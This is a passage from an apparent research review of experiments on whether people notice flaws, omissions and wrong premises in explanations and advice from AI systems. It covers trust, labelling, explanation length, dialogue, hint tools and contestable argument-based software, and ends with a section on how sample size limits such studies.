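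The figures may exaggerate the influence of advice. Both experiments excluded people who could not later identify the advice and its source, and the 2023 study lost 59 percent of its sample this way. Those who remained had probably paid more attention to the advice than most people would. Neither experiment had a group that received no advice, so the results can't show how many people the advice moved in each direction.

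Later work suggests that the effect extends beyond trolley problems but has limits. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reported two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did, but it had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether the influence lasts. First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from fixed moral rules or for whatever had the best overall consequences, and then judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone again. The researchers used each set of answers to estimate how strongly a person leaned towards rules and, separately,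 towards consequences.

One chatbot argued from rules and the other from consequences. Each strengthened people's leaning towards its own kind of argument, and neither changed the other leaning significantly. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and 0.98 in that towards consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had adopted the principles and weren't just being agreeable. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so people who remembered some of their earlier answers would have produced a similar pattern.

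### What a missing objection can mean

Suppose a woman who usually puts safety first reads that the assistant put privacy first, and she doesn't object. She may have missed the ranking, or she may not care much which value comes first. She may also have thought about the father's independence and changed her mind, or noticed the difference and decided not to object. Only missing the ranking is a failure of detection, but an experiment that just counts objections would treat all four cases the same.

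Weakly held views explain part of the choice-blindness results. In both the moral survey and the Argentine experiments, people were more likely to notice a reversal when they felt strongly about the statement. In Argentina, each side was also better at noticing changes on the issues that mattered most to it. Government supporters were better with answers about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were better with answers about accusations of corruption.

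Weak views can't easily explain all the missed reversals, though. In the moral survey, people missed 31 percent of the reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. Accepting a reversed answer also doesn't mean that someone has given up the commitment behind their original one. When Rieznik and colleagues told participants that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed, none of those in the face-to-face version changed their intended vote.

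The participants in the park believed they were explaining what they had thought all along. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg suggest that their results may show a healthy flexibility, since certainty about complicated moral questions can be a fault. That is a fair point about moral opinions, but it describes these participants poorly, because changing one's mind for a good reason requires knowing that there are two positions and preferring the new one. *Depolarizing American voters*, a study that gave people false feedback about their survey answers, may explain the results better. It suggests that people treat their recorded answers as evidence of what they think and work out the reasons from there.

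People who followed advice at least knew that it came from someone else. Some of them may have changed their minds sensibly, and the arguments about the bridge are simple enough for people to think of without help. But if good reasons were the main cause of the changes, supplying them should have made a visible difference. The persistence that Lyu and colleagues found doesn't show whether people had good reasons either, because people can keep a conclusion for weeks whether they reached it by careful thought or after hearing only one side.

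### How to tell these cases apart

An experiment could separate the four explanations by measuring people's values before they read anything. Participants would say which value should come first in a dozen cases like the medicine case, then answer again a week later. Anyone whose answers changed with nothing to prompt it would have no stable ranking for those cases. The researchers should ask about particular cases rather than safety and privacy in general, because a person can reasonably rank the same two values differently in different situations.

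Some weeks later, participants would read an explanation of each case. Half of the explanations would use the participant's own ranking, as clean explanations, and half would reverse it. Some reversed rankings would come with a good reason, some with a poor one and some with none. Participants would first give their own verdict and say whether they objected to anything. The researchers would ask only afterwards which value the system had put first and whether the participant agreed with that. Finally, the researchers would point out any difference from the participant's earlier answers, present the best case for each side, and ask the participant to rank the values in some new cases.

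| What happened | Names the system's ranking? | Response when the difference is pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the ranking | No | Objects and returns to the earlier ranking |
| Holds the value weakly | Either | Has no firm preference, as in the first two sessions |
| Changed their mind | Yes | Defends the new ranking and applies it to new cases |
| Noticed but kept quiet | Yes | Says that they had disagreed all along |

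People might claim afterwards that they had disagreed all along, so the researchers should give more weight to answers collected before they revealed the difference. They should also compare the effects of good and poor reasons. If people changed their rankings as often after a poor reason as after a good one, it would be hard to call most of those changes reasonable.

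## Do trust and length make errors harder to catch?

People may not check the care assistant's claim that the missed tablet was only a vitamin if they trust the assistant, and they may never read the claim closely if it is one of twenty arguments. The evidence on both possible effects comes from studies of news comments, tables of figures, quiz answers, reasons given by robots, and logical proofs, none of which set out attacks between arguments.

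### The same flaw under different labels

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people in the United States to judge the reasoning in 32 short comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, an error in reasoning that can still sound convincing. For example, one commenter argued that a long tradition of fearing snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to it. Participants rated each comment from 1 (not at all logically accurate) to 5 (completely logically accurate). The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups, which read the same pool of comments but were told different things about who wrote them. At the end, participants also rated how much they trusted the commenter.

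| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 |

All five groups rated the fallacious comments lower than the sound ones, but the difference was about three times as large for people who saw no label, or one that put AI first, as for people who saw either of the other two labels. People who saw those other two labels also spent about three minutes less in total, or six seconds less per comment, which fits with less careful reading. They were about as confident in their judgments as everyone else, so they probably didn't realize they were missing more of the flaws.

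The human label raised the ratings of the bad reasoning but not those of the sound comments, although the scale left room for them to rise. If the label had made people more generous, they would have rated both higher. This looks more like a fall in d-prime than a change in response bias, although rating logical accuracy is not the same as flagging an error.

Ratings did not differ significantly between the group shown the AI label and the group shown no label, which complicates the common idea that people over-trust AI in particular. If they did, the AI label should have made them more lenient. People became lenient when they believed that a person had done the thinking. Asked how the comments had been produced, they generally took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse. Readers might likewise be more lenient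 toward the care assistant's explanation if it said that a nurse had written it with the help of software.

Accurate labelling would not necessarily solve this problem. People using AI assistance wrote all the comments, whatever the label, so the accurate label was one of the two that made the fallacies harder to spot.

These comments were on fairly neutral news topics, however, and people may defer more to software about a diagnosis or a calculation. We also don't know who the unlabelled group thought had written the comments. In the experiments on moral advice, ChatGPT changed people's judgments nearly as much as an unnamed adviser did, so a reader who is alert to bad reasoning in an AI's comment may still follow an AI's advice.

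Some fallacies were also harder to spot than others. People gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalizations, which draw a conclusion from too few cases, and to false dilemmas, which present only two options when there are more. They gave lower ratings to slippery slopes, which predict an unlikely chain of disasters, and to appeals to what most people believe. The first two fallacies depend on something the comment leaves out, so their higher ratings may be another sign that people have trouble noticing omissions.

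### Do people who like AI miss more of its errors?

An average can hide large differences between readers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, though the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors. Participants saw ten tables, each with one extracted figure, and said whether the figure was correct, so the study tested how well they checked facts rather than arguments. The analysis used the last seven tables, in which four figures were wrong and three were right.

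A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. They describe attitudes to AI as the strongest predictor of performance.

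The sceptics may not have been better at telling right from wrong, because they also rejected more of the correct figures. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so someone would score 57 percent by rejecting everything and 43 percent by accepting everything. Sceptics could therefore have gained some of their accuracy just by objecting more often. In a workplace where most figures were right, the same habit would lower their accuracy.

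Detection depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants caught 82 percent of the figures with a mistake such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent when they had to apply the reporting rules to see that a figure was the wrong one to use. This last task is a little like catching a wrong attack, because the reader has to see why something on the page doesn't serve its purpose. These rates come from very few tables, so the exact percentages may reflect those tables as much as the kinds of error.

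Beck and colleagues had no group that checked figures attributed to a person, so their results are compatible with those of Nahar and colleagues. An AI label might not make the average reader less careful, even though people who like AI check its work less carefully than people who don't.

### Trust as a cause and as a result

In the moral-verdict study, people who missed the planted error trusted the response more than those who flagged it. They may have checked the explanation less because they trusted it, or missing the error may have given them less reason to lose trust, or both. The results can't separate these possibilities because trust was measured after people had read the explanation.

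Nahar and colleagues' trust ratings have the same weakness. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so we can be fairly sure that the labels changed how people judged the fallacies, but not that they did so by raising trust. Participants rated the commenter only after reading 16 fallacious comments, and those who had found little wrong with the comments would naturally think better of their writer.

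Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring attitudes a week before participants had a chance to catch or miss any errors. But they could not assign people's attitudes toward AI. Someone who likes AI may also be less careful in general, or may have learned from using good software that checking it is rarely worth the effort.

A more convincing test would change trust before people read anything. Researchers could tell a random half of the readers that the care assistant had a good record and tell the rest that it had a poor one. They would ask a quick question to confirm that trust differed between the groups, then give both groups the same flawed and clean explanations. If trust lowers scrutiny, the trusting group should have a lower d-prime. If trust only makes people reluctant to complain, the trusting group should have lower detection and false-alarm rates but about the same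 d-prime.

Testing the opposite effect, whether knowing about an error changes trust, requires a separate experiment. Researchers point out the error to a random half of the readers, then ask everyone how much they trust the explanation. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference in trust between them can be attributed to knowing about the error.

Beck and colleagues came close to the first of these designs. The first three figures were all correct for a random half of their participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the remaining seven. The result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a few correct answers don't immediately make people less careful. However, the early figures may never have changed anyone's trust. Participants could probably discover the early errors only by catching them, and the researchers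 didn't measure whether the two groups came to trust the AI differently.

### Longer explanations and confidence

In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (median length 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a sentence of about nine words stating the model's confidence level.

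Steyvers and colleagues found that people were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person would give a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the statistical test favoured no real difference between the two conditions. Explicit statements of certainty also strongly affected confidence, unlike the confident tone in the moral-verdict study.

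Both percentages are well below the 70 percent rate at which readers in the moral-verdict study could tell explanations with an omission from clean ones. But Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence in an answer rather than detection of flawed reasoning, and many of their questions required specialist knowledge, such as physics, that participants didn't have, so reading an explanation carefully couldn't help them much.

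Length also varied with content. The researchers got short explanations by telling the model to use as few words as possible, so the long ones usually contained more reasons. It can be reasonable to be more confident after reading more reasons, but the reasons for wrong answers raised confidence too.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found the opposite result for trust. The study concerned software agents that choose actions based on beliefs, goals and preferences. A full explanation lists all the reasons for an action, while a contrastive explanation gives only the reasons for choosing it over a particular alternative, so it is usually shorter. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none.

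On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Trust in the group given no explanations fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. In two of the six scenarios, people given the full explanation were also less inclined to believe the system had done the right thing than people given none.

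The study planted no errors, so although longer explanations may have made people more critical, it could not test whether they caught more errors. Winikoff suspects that explanations may reduce trust when they are too long or too complex. The results may also differ from those of Steyvers and colleagues because of the subject matter. Most people can judge for themselves what a robot should do with a pancake, so a long list of reasons may look odd, while a long answer to a hard exam question may look knowledgeable.

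When people saw both versions, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios, preferred the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two.

As in the work by Steyvers and colleagues, the shorter explanations left things out. In one of Winikoff's worked examples, an agent picks up its own staff card to get free but poor coffee from the kitchen rather than good but expensive coffee from a shop. The full explanation has six parts, including two preferences, one for its own card over a colleague's and one for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the contrastive explanation keeps only two parts, that it had the card and that it preferred to use it.

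That reply answers the question sensibly, but it no longer includes the preference for kitchen coffee. Someone who thought the agent should care more about quality than cost would find nothing in it to object to. An argumentative explanation could omit a value priority in the same way if the reader asked about a choice other than the one the priority had settled. Readers can sometimes tell that a shortened explanation is missing something. In one scenario where people preferred the full version, the contrastive one didn't mention that the pancake was ready to be flipped, and Winikoff thinks this may explain the preference.

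### What people like in a proof

Logical proofs are closer to formal argument structures, since they show step by step how a conclusion follows from stated rules, but they contain no attacks. *In the Head of the Beholder* reports a series of studies that compared tree-shaped proofs with written ones, and varied their length and whether readers could interact with them. Looking back on those studies in *In the Heart of the Beholder*, Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) say that participants clearly preferred shorter proofs and tree-shaped ones, especially if they were good at logical reasoning, but that it was difficult to draw quantitative conclusions.

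When *STL* (2023) compared text, trees and formulas as ways of presenting logical statements, however, participants tended to prefer text. They performed about equally well with all three.

Borgwardt and colleagues also tested whether readers need to see less of a proof when they already know some of the background. Their 95 online participants each studied two proofs about invented worlds, with each step hidden until they clicked to open it. Before one of the proofs, they watched a video that taught them the background to about half of its steps. The researchers expected participants to open fewer steps in that proof, find it easier and finish it sooner, but none of these measures differed significantly between the two proofs.

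Interviews with seven people who knew some logic suggested why. People could pass the comprehension test by following the wording of the questions, without looking at the proof. Some who had watched the video still opened every step because they doubted what they had learned. A good comprehension score is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked a proof, and opening every step may reflect either care or uncertainty.

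Another experiment in the same series asked 63 computer science students to judge whether statements followed from a set of rules. This task is closer to detecting flawed reasoning because students had to reject conclusions that didn't follow. Students who saw no explanation of a similar example averaged 21.2 correct answers out of 24, while those who saw one of two kinds of explanation averaged 21.5 and 20.8. The explanations neither helped nor hurt, but scores were already so high without them that there was little room for improvement.

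### More places to look, and more to skim

None of these studies lengthened an explanation without changing its content and then counted how many planted errors people caught. There are good reasons to expect length to make errors harder to catch in some ways and easier in others.

A longer explanation can make a flaw easier to find by giving readers more to check. If the care assistant says only that the tablet was unimportant, the reader has little basis for judging the claim. If it adds that the tablet was a vitamin that the father takes for his blood pressure, the reader has reason to suspect a mistake. Spelling out every premise also leaves fewer gaps for readers to fill without noticing. And when errors are accidental, an explanation with more steps may contain more of them, which gives the reader more chances to find one.

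But readers have limited patience. If they check only some of the steps, each extra step makes them less likely to check the flawed one. A longer explanation also gives even patient readers more chances to object to a sound step.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose an explanation has one flawed step, and a reader who checks that step notices the flaw half the time. The reader also wrongly objects to 3 percent of the sound steps they check, and flags the explanation if they object to any step. The calculation assumes that the reader judges each step independently and, when skimming, chooses which steps to check at random.

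| Explanation and reader | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, checks all | 56% | 14% | 1.22 |
| 15 steps, checks all | 67% | 37% | 0.79 |
| 15 steps, checks 5 | 28% | 14% | 0.49 |

When explanations are longer, the patient reader flags more of the flawed ones, but some of the extra flags come from objections to sound steps, and d-prime falls by about a third. The skimming reader raises no more false alarms but catches only half as many flawed explanations. Longer explanations also give readers more to check a claim against, which could offset some of these losses, but the calculation leaves this out.

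Evidence that real readers skim is mostly indirect. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. That half rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so even a little extra work seems to make people less willing to object. A bonus for the most accurate 10 percent of participants made no meaningful difference, but it was only 75 pence.

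Reading time is not a reliable sign of scrutiny either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with various kinds of help, and the correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.10. Beck and colleagues also found almost no simple correlation. After adjusting for other differences between people, they found that those who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. People may take longer because they are careful or confused.

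Researchers could separate the effect of text length from the effect of the number of arguments by planting the same error in three versions of an explanation. One would be short, one would make the same arguments in more words, and one would add further arguments. Each would need a counterpart without the error. If people skim long text, d-prime should be lower for both longer versions than for the short one. If the difficulty is having more arguments to judge, d-prime should be lower only for the version with added arguments.

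Length might be less of a problem in argumentative explanations than in ordinary text, because the attacks show which arguments affect the verdict. A reader can start with the argument for "do not tell", look at what attacks it and what attacks those attackers, and ignore ten arguments about the father's diet that connect to none of them. But this shortcut works only if the explanation shows every attack. Suppose one of those ten arguments is that grapefruit is dangerous with his heart medicine, which contradicts the claim that the tablet was only a vitamin. If the explanation doesn't show that attack, a reader who follows only the attacks shown will skip the one argument that could have exposed the error.

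## What helps people find an error and correct it?

A reader who skips the argument about grapefruit might still find the error with some help. They could ask the assistant why it claimed the tablet was only a vitamin, or software could mark that claim as doubtful. Dialogue mainly changes what readers understand, while hints and warnings direct their attention. Editing tools help only after the reader has found an error. In this case, one could let the reader correct the claim about the tablet and see what verdict follows.

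### Dialogue

*An empirical evaluation of argumentation in explaining inconsistency tolerant query answering*, by Hecham, Arioua and colleagues, describes two experiments from 2017 in which computer science students read short sets of contradictory facts. In one set, Jude is a snake and a puma, all snakes wear sunglasses, all pumas wear running shoes, and nobody can be both a snake and a puma. The system accepts a conclusion only if it holds whichever way the contradiction is resolved, so the answer to "Does Jude wear sunglasses?" is no. This rule matches the cautious reading of Dung's model, but the students saw only ordinary sentences.

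One group read the one-line explanation that Jude is a puma. The other read a scripted conversation in which Alice objects that Jude is a snake, and Bob replies that Jude is a puma and can't be both. Everyone then answered a new question about the same facts, such as whether Jude wears running shoes (the correct answer is again no). The table shows the share of correct answers across seven such sets.

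| | One-line explanation | Scripted dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (84 people) | 69.3% | 67.1% |
| Second experiment (38 people) | 58.5% | 77.3% |

For the second experiment, the researchers changed Bob's lines so that he said Jude was "possibly" a puma and that, since both were possible, it was safer to assume that Jude was not wearing sunglasses. Hecham and colleagues conclude that dialogue works better when it makes the explainer's intent clear. But Bob's new sentence also nearly states the rule that the students needed for the next question, and that rule is missing from the one-line explanation.

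The result is also less reliable than it looks. About half of the gap arose because the one-line group did worse than its counterpart in the first experiment. That group got 58.5 percent of answers right, barely above the 57 percent that someone would get by answering "no" every time. The reported p-value of 0.0012 matches a standard test that treats all 266 answers as independent, but each student gave seven of them.

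Both experiments tested understanding, and neither planted an error. Some students in the first experiment still objected, without being asked to look for mistakes, that Bob was claiming things that weren't exactly true, since Jude might just as well be a snake. They were right that Bob had overstated his premise. The researchers rewrote the dialogue in response but don't say how many students complained.

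The students could only read Bob and Alice's conversation, but in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues let some participants choose what to ask. All 97 participants had to find out why a home robot had lost its internet connection. One group of 49 got a single explanation based on assumptions about what they already knew. The other 48 could ask the robot up to four questions, phrased as counterarguments, and stop whenever they liked.

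The dialogue group averaged 2.60 correct answers on four multiple-choice comprehension questions, compared with 0.30 for the single-explanation group. The dialogue group was also more satisfied (3.57 against 2.94 out of 5). People who asked more than one question averaged 3.02 correct answers, compared with 1.18 for those who asked only one. However, they chose how many questions to ask, so the more careful participants may have asked more.

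A score of 0.30 is well below the average of 1 that guessing would have produced if each question had four options. The single explanation therefore probably left out much of what the test covered. If so, the experiment mainly shows that people learn more when they can get more information.

This study also measured understanding, which could help people detect errors. Someone who learns that the assistant believes the tablet was a vitamin is in a better position to object. Users can put forward counterarguments, but even a good one doesn't change the system's knowledge. The dialogue succeeds when the user's picture of what the system knows implies the system's decision, and Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every completed dialogue can succeed in this sense. If the user's picture conflicts with the system's arguments, only the user's picture changes. This design suits the researchers'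 purpose, which was to help people understand decisions whether or not they agreed with them. Contestability also requires that a correct objection change what the system believes.

### Hints and questions

In *Hybrid Intelligence for Logical Fallacy Detection*, Kutepova and Al-Khatib (2025) tested whether people could detect fallacies in short statements written in ordinary language. Eighty students and recent graduates each judged ten statements, seven fallacious and three sound. Sixty worked alone, and the other twenty used a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an older language model. The chatbot asked them to explain each answer and gave a hint if they wanted one, but did not tell them whether they were right.

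The paper's main measure is the F1-score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that were correct. It rose from 0.76 without the chatbot to 0.90 with it. But because most of the ten statements were fallacious, someone who flagged all of them would have scored 0.82, higher than the people without the chatbot. The paper gives no false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate them from its results for each set of statements.

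| | Alone | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious statements flagged | 303 of 420 (72%) | 131 of 140 (94%) |
| Sound statements flagged | 82 of 180 (46%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| d-prime | 0.70 | 1.86 |

The chatbot group was much better at telling fallacious statements from sound ones, but the chatbot may not account for the whole difference. The researchers admitted only people with a strong record on earlier tasks to that group, so its members may have been better at this from the start. They used hints in only 22.5 percent of cases, though having to explain their answers to a chatbot that asked for more detail may have helped. Kutepova and Al-Khatib also suggest that some people did better simply because they believed they had help.

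Both groups struggled to recognize sound statements. One such statement was that mandatory vaccination would limit the spread of flu and protect vulnerable people. The researchers suspect that people's opinions on such topics affected their judgments. Participants also asked for more hints on sound statements than on any type of fallacy. If ten in 100 statements were fallacious, only about one in five of the statements the chatbot group flagged would be fallacious.

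The results look better when the paper breaks them down by type of fallacy, because each category contains only fallacious statements and a false alarm was impossible. Precision was therefore perfect, meaning that every flag was correct, but the paper concludes from this that people are highly precise.

Another approach is to phrase part of an explanation as a question. Instead of stating that the father took yesterday's dose, the assistant could ask, "Does yesterday's dose make it safe to miss today's?" A reader who tried to answer would probably notice the wrong attack. A question would help less with the false premise, because a reader asked whether the tablet was only a vitamin would still have to check the record. If whoever writes the questions doesn't know where the error is, they would need to ask about every step, and readers might start to doubt the sound ones. In the moral-verdict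 study, a language model told to check for missing premises similarly flagged half of the clean explanations.

### Tools that mark suspected errors

Software can also look for errors before the reader does. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag, a tool that checks the long step-by-step reasoning some language models write before they answer. The tool splits the text into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims against the web and translates inferences into formulas that a logic program can test. It displays the reasoning as a diagram, with suspected errors in red and lines leading to the later steps that rely on them. The diagram shows premises and conclusions but no attacks.

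Chen and colleagues tested how well the tool detected errors in 13 pieces of reasoning containing 1,171 checkable sentences. On average it found 80 percent of the errors, but only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged contained one. A language model with a simple prompt found 66 percent of the errors, and 43 percent of its flags were correct. The researchers deliberately favoured finding more errors over avoiding false alarms, because a false alarm gives the reader one extra sentence to check, while a missed error may force them to search the whole text.

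That trade-off is reasonable if readers check the flags, but readers who simply believe them will reject a lot of sound reasoning. The experiment on deceptive explanations of news headlines gives some reason for concern, because participants shifted their judgments towards whatever label the AI system gave, right or wrong.

The tool's rules would also cause problems in the medicine case. It flags a factual claim if the web has no evidence about it or the evidence conflicts. No website will have a record of what was in the father's pill box, so the tool could flag both the false claim that the tablet was a vitamin and the true claim that it was heart medicine. It also flags any inference that depends on an unstated assumption. This could expose omissions that readers tend to fill in without noticing, but it would also flag assumptions left unstated because they are obvious.

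Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two pieces of reasoning that both contained errors. They gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate wrong steps. One mathematics student traced a wrong answer back through 97 steps to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. The paper concludes that the tool helps people pinpoint errors better than reading plain text does, but no group read plain text for comparison. The evidence from users consists of ratings, interviews and two case studies, which don't include a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

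The interviews showed that participants could diagnose a factual error straight away when the tool gave them the evidence against it, but subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. One participant said that finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". A red mark might likewise get a reader to look at the remark about yesterday's dose without helping them say what is wrong with it.

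### What a correction does to the verdict

Some argumentative programs let readers change the explanation and recompute the verdict. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web application that does this. The user enters a yes-or-no claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030". A language model writes and scores arguments for and against it, and a rule such as DF-QuAD computes the verdict. The user can then change a score with a slider, add a supporting or attacking argument, or type in a fact that the program turns into an argument.

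The effect of these changes is predictable when the arguments form a tree, so that each argument supports or attacks only one other. An argument is on the claim's side if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks. An attacker of an attacker is therefore on the claim's side, as in reinstatement. Raising the starting score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding another argument to that side, cannot lower the claim's final strength. The same changes on the opposing side cannot raise it.

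Both properties follow from the DF-QuAD formula. Strengthening or adding a supporter cannot reduce *sup*, because the formula subtracts the product (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)… from 1, and neither change can increase that product. An argument's final strength never falls when its starting score or *sup* rises, and never rises when *att* rises. The effect of a change therefore reverses direction at each attack as it passes up the tree towards the claim, and returns to its original direction after an even number of attacks.

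Under these properties, such a change can't hurt the claim, but it may not help. The table shows what happens in the medicine case with the false vitamin argument if a reader makes one of three changes. The starting scores are the same as before: 0.5 for "tell the daughter", 0.8 for the safety argument A, 0.6 for the privacy argument B and 1 for the vitamin argument. The new scores are invented.

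| Reader's change | Final strength of A | Final strength of "tell her" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20 |
| Raises A's starting score to 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Adds "the record lists it as heart medicine" (0.9), attacking the vitamin argument | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Adds "his daughter phones every Sunday" (0.9), supporting the claim | 0 | 0.65 |

Raising A's score doesn't help, because the vitamin argument still cancels A completely. The right correction is the argument about the record, which cuts the vitamin argument's strength to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so A recovers to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.72. The claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.72 − 0.6) = 0.56, and the verdict changes to telling her.

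The remark about Sunday phone calls is irrelevant, but it gives the claim an even higher score and leaves the false premise in place. The two properties apply to both this change and the good one, because they concern only scores and positions in the tree. An experimenter who judged corrections by the final verdict would conclude that this reader had succeeded, so a good test should also record which argument people changed and why.

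Wrong attacks are also hard to correct. Dejl and colleagues describe changing scores and adding arguments, but not deleting an arrow. A reader who wanted to cancel the remark about yesterday's dose would have to lower the program's confidence in a true statement or add an argument that the remark is irrelevant. The slider is labelled "base confidence", which may lead people to consider only whether a statement is true.

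The application generates at most two layers of arguments to avoid overloading users, but its largest setting allows each argument four supporters and four attackers. That makes eight arguments in the first layer and 64 in the second. The paper reports no user tests, so it offers no evidence on how well people find mistakes in argument trees of any size.

### Corrections that carry over to other cases

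In ArgLLM-App, a correction affects only the decision at hand. ArgEval, the treatment program described in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, reuses the same general arguments for many patients, so correcting one case can change the advice in others. The developers corrected its recommendations for an 85-year-old man with a brain tumour and reran the program on all 360 invented patients. The share of its 3,240 treatment scores that matched the reference answers rose from 80 to 88 percent.

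For the man himself, the matches rose from seven treatments out of nine to all nine. The two new matches were surgery and 60-gray radiotherapy. The score for surgery fell from 0.51 to 0.02 after the developers spelled out that surgeons cannot safely remove a tumour from the thalamus, deep in the brain. The score for radiotherapy fell only from 0.51 to 0.50, just inside the range that counted as "not recommended".

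This shows that one good correction can greatly improve the program's advice, though a mistaken one would spread to other patients just as easily. The developers made the correction themselves, using reference answers that showed which recommendations were wrong. A doctor using the program would first have to notice that a recommendation was wrong, and the experiments didn't test whether doctors could do this. They measured how closely the program's advice matched the reference answers.

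### Writing the arguments

Adding an argument can also be harder than moving a slider. In the 2026 study *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, Scheffers watched five researchers in AI and law build a program to classify reports of online fraud. They wrote if-then rules and could say which should take priority when two conflicted, and the software worked out the attacks between arguments. Three participants worked without a language model, and the other two could use one and chose ChatGPT. All five had 75 minutes, which Scheffers knew was too short to finish.

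The group of three found it hard to understand the attacks from the rules they had written. The work went more smoothly once they began drawing the arguments and attacks on paper. They also got stuck on whether an unsupported statement was false or merely unknown. They thought some clues, such as an offer that seems too good to be true, were suggestive but weak, and they wished they could attach numbers to them. A system with starting scores would allow that, though they would have had to decide what the numbers should be.

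The pair with ChatGPT started faster and felt less overwhelmed. But the rules ChatGPT produced were too closely tied to the example cases, so the pair switched to working from the legal definition of fraud. Neither group captured that definition entirely correctly.

The first group's published rules also appear to contain a slip. One rule uses "you receive" for getting the product and the next uses only "receive", and a program that matches names exactly would treat these as unrelated facts. Scheffers doesn't mention the difference, and the study wasn't designed to test whether participants could find errors in their rules.

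With only five participants, the study can't show how common these difficulties are, and building a whole program is harder than contesting one decision. A reader who objects to the vitamin claim needs to add only one argument to an existing structure. But attaching it in the right place requires understanding the attacks, which these participants had trouble with even though they had written the rules themselves and some already knew the theory.

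## How much can small laboratory studies support?

Many of the experiments on argumentative explanations had fewer than a hundred participants, and a few had fewer than ten. Researchers can easily calculate how imprecise a small sample makes a detection rate, but they can less easily judge how far a rate from any laboratory study, large or small, would hold for people dealing with a bank or a hospital. Those people read different explanations, probably expect fewer errors and have more to lose.

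### Sample size and precision

Suppose eight people read the explanation with the false vitamin claim and five of them catch the error. The detection rate is 62.5 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 24.5 to 91.5 percent. If the true rate were 24.5 percent, five or more of the eight would catch the error only 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 91.5 percent, five or fewer would catch it only 2.5 percent of the time. The result is therefore compatible with three-quarters of people missing the error and with nearly everyone catching it. If ten times as many people took part and 50 of 80 caught the error, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 51 to 73 percent, about a third as wide.

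Comparing two groups takes more people. Power is the chance that an experiment will give a statistically significant result if the difference is real, and researchers often aim for 80 percent. For detection rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A study needs about 97 people per group to distinguish a 40 percent detection rate from a 60 percent one, and nearly 390 per group to distinguish 40 percent from 50 percent.

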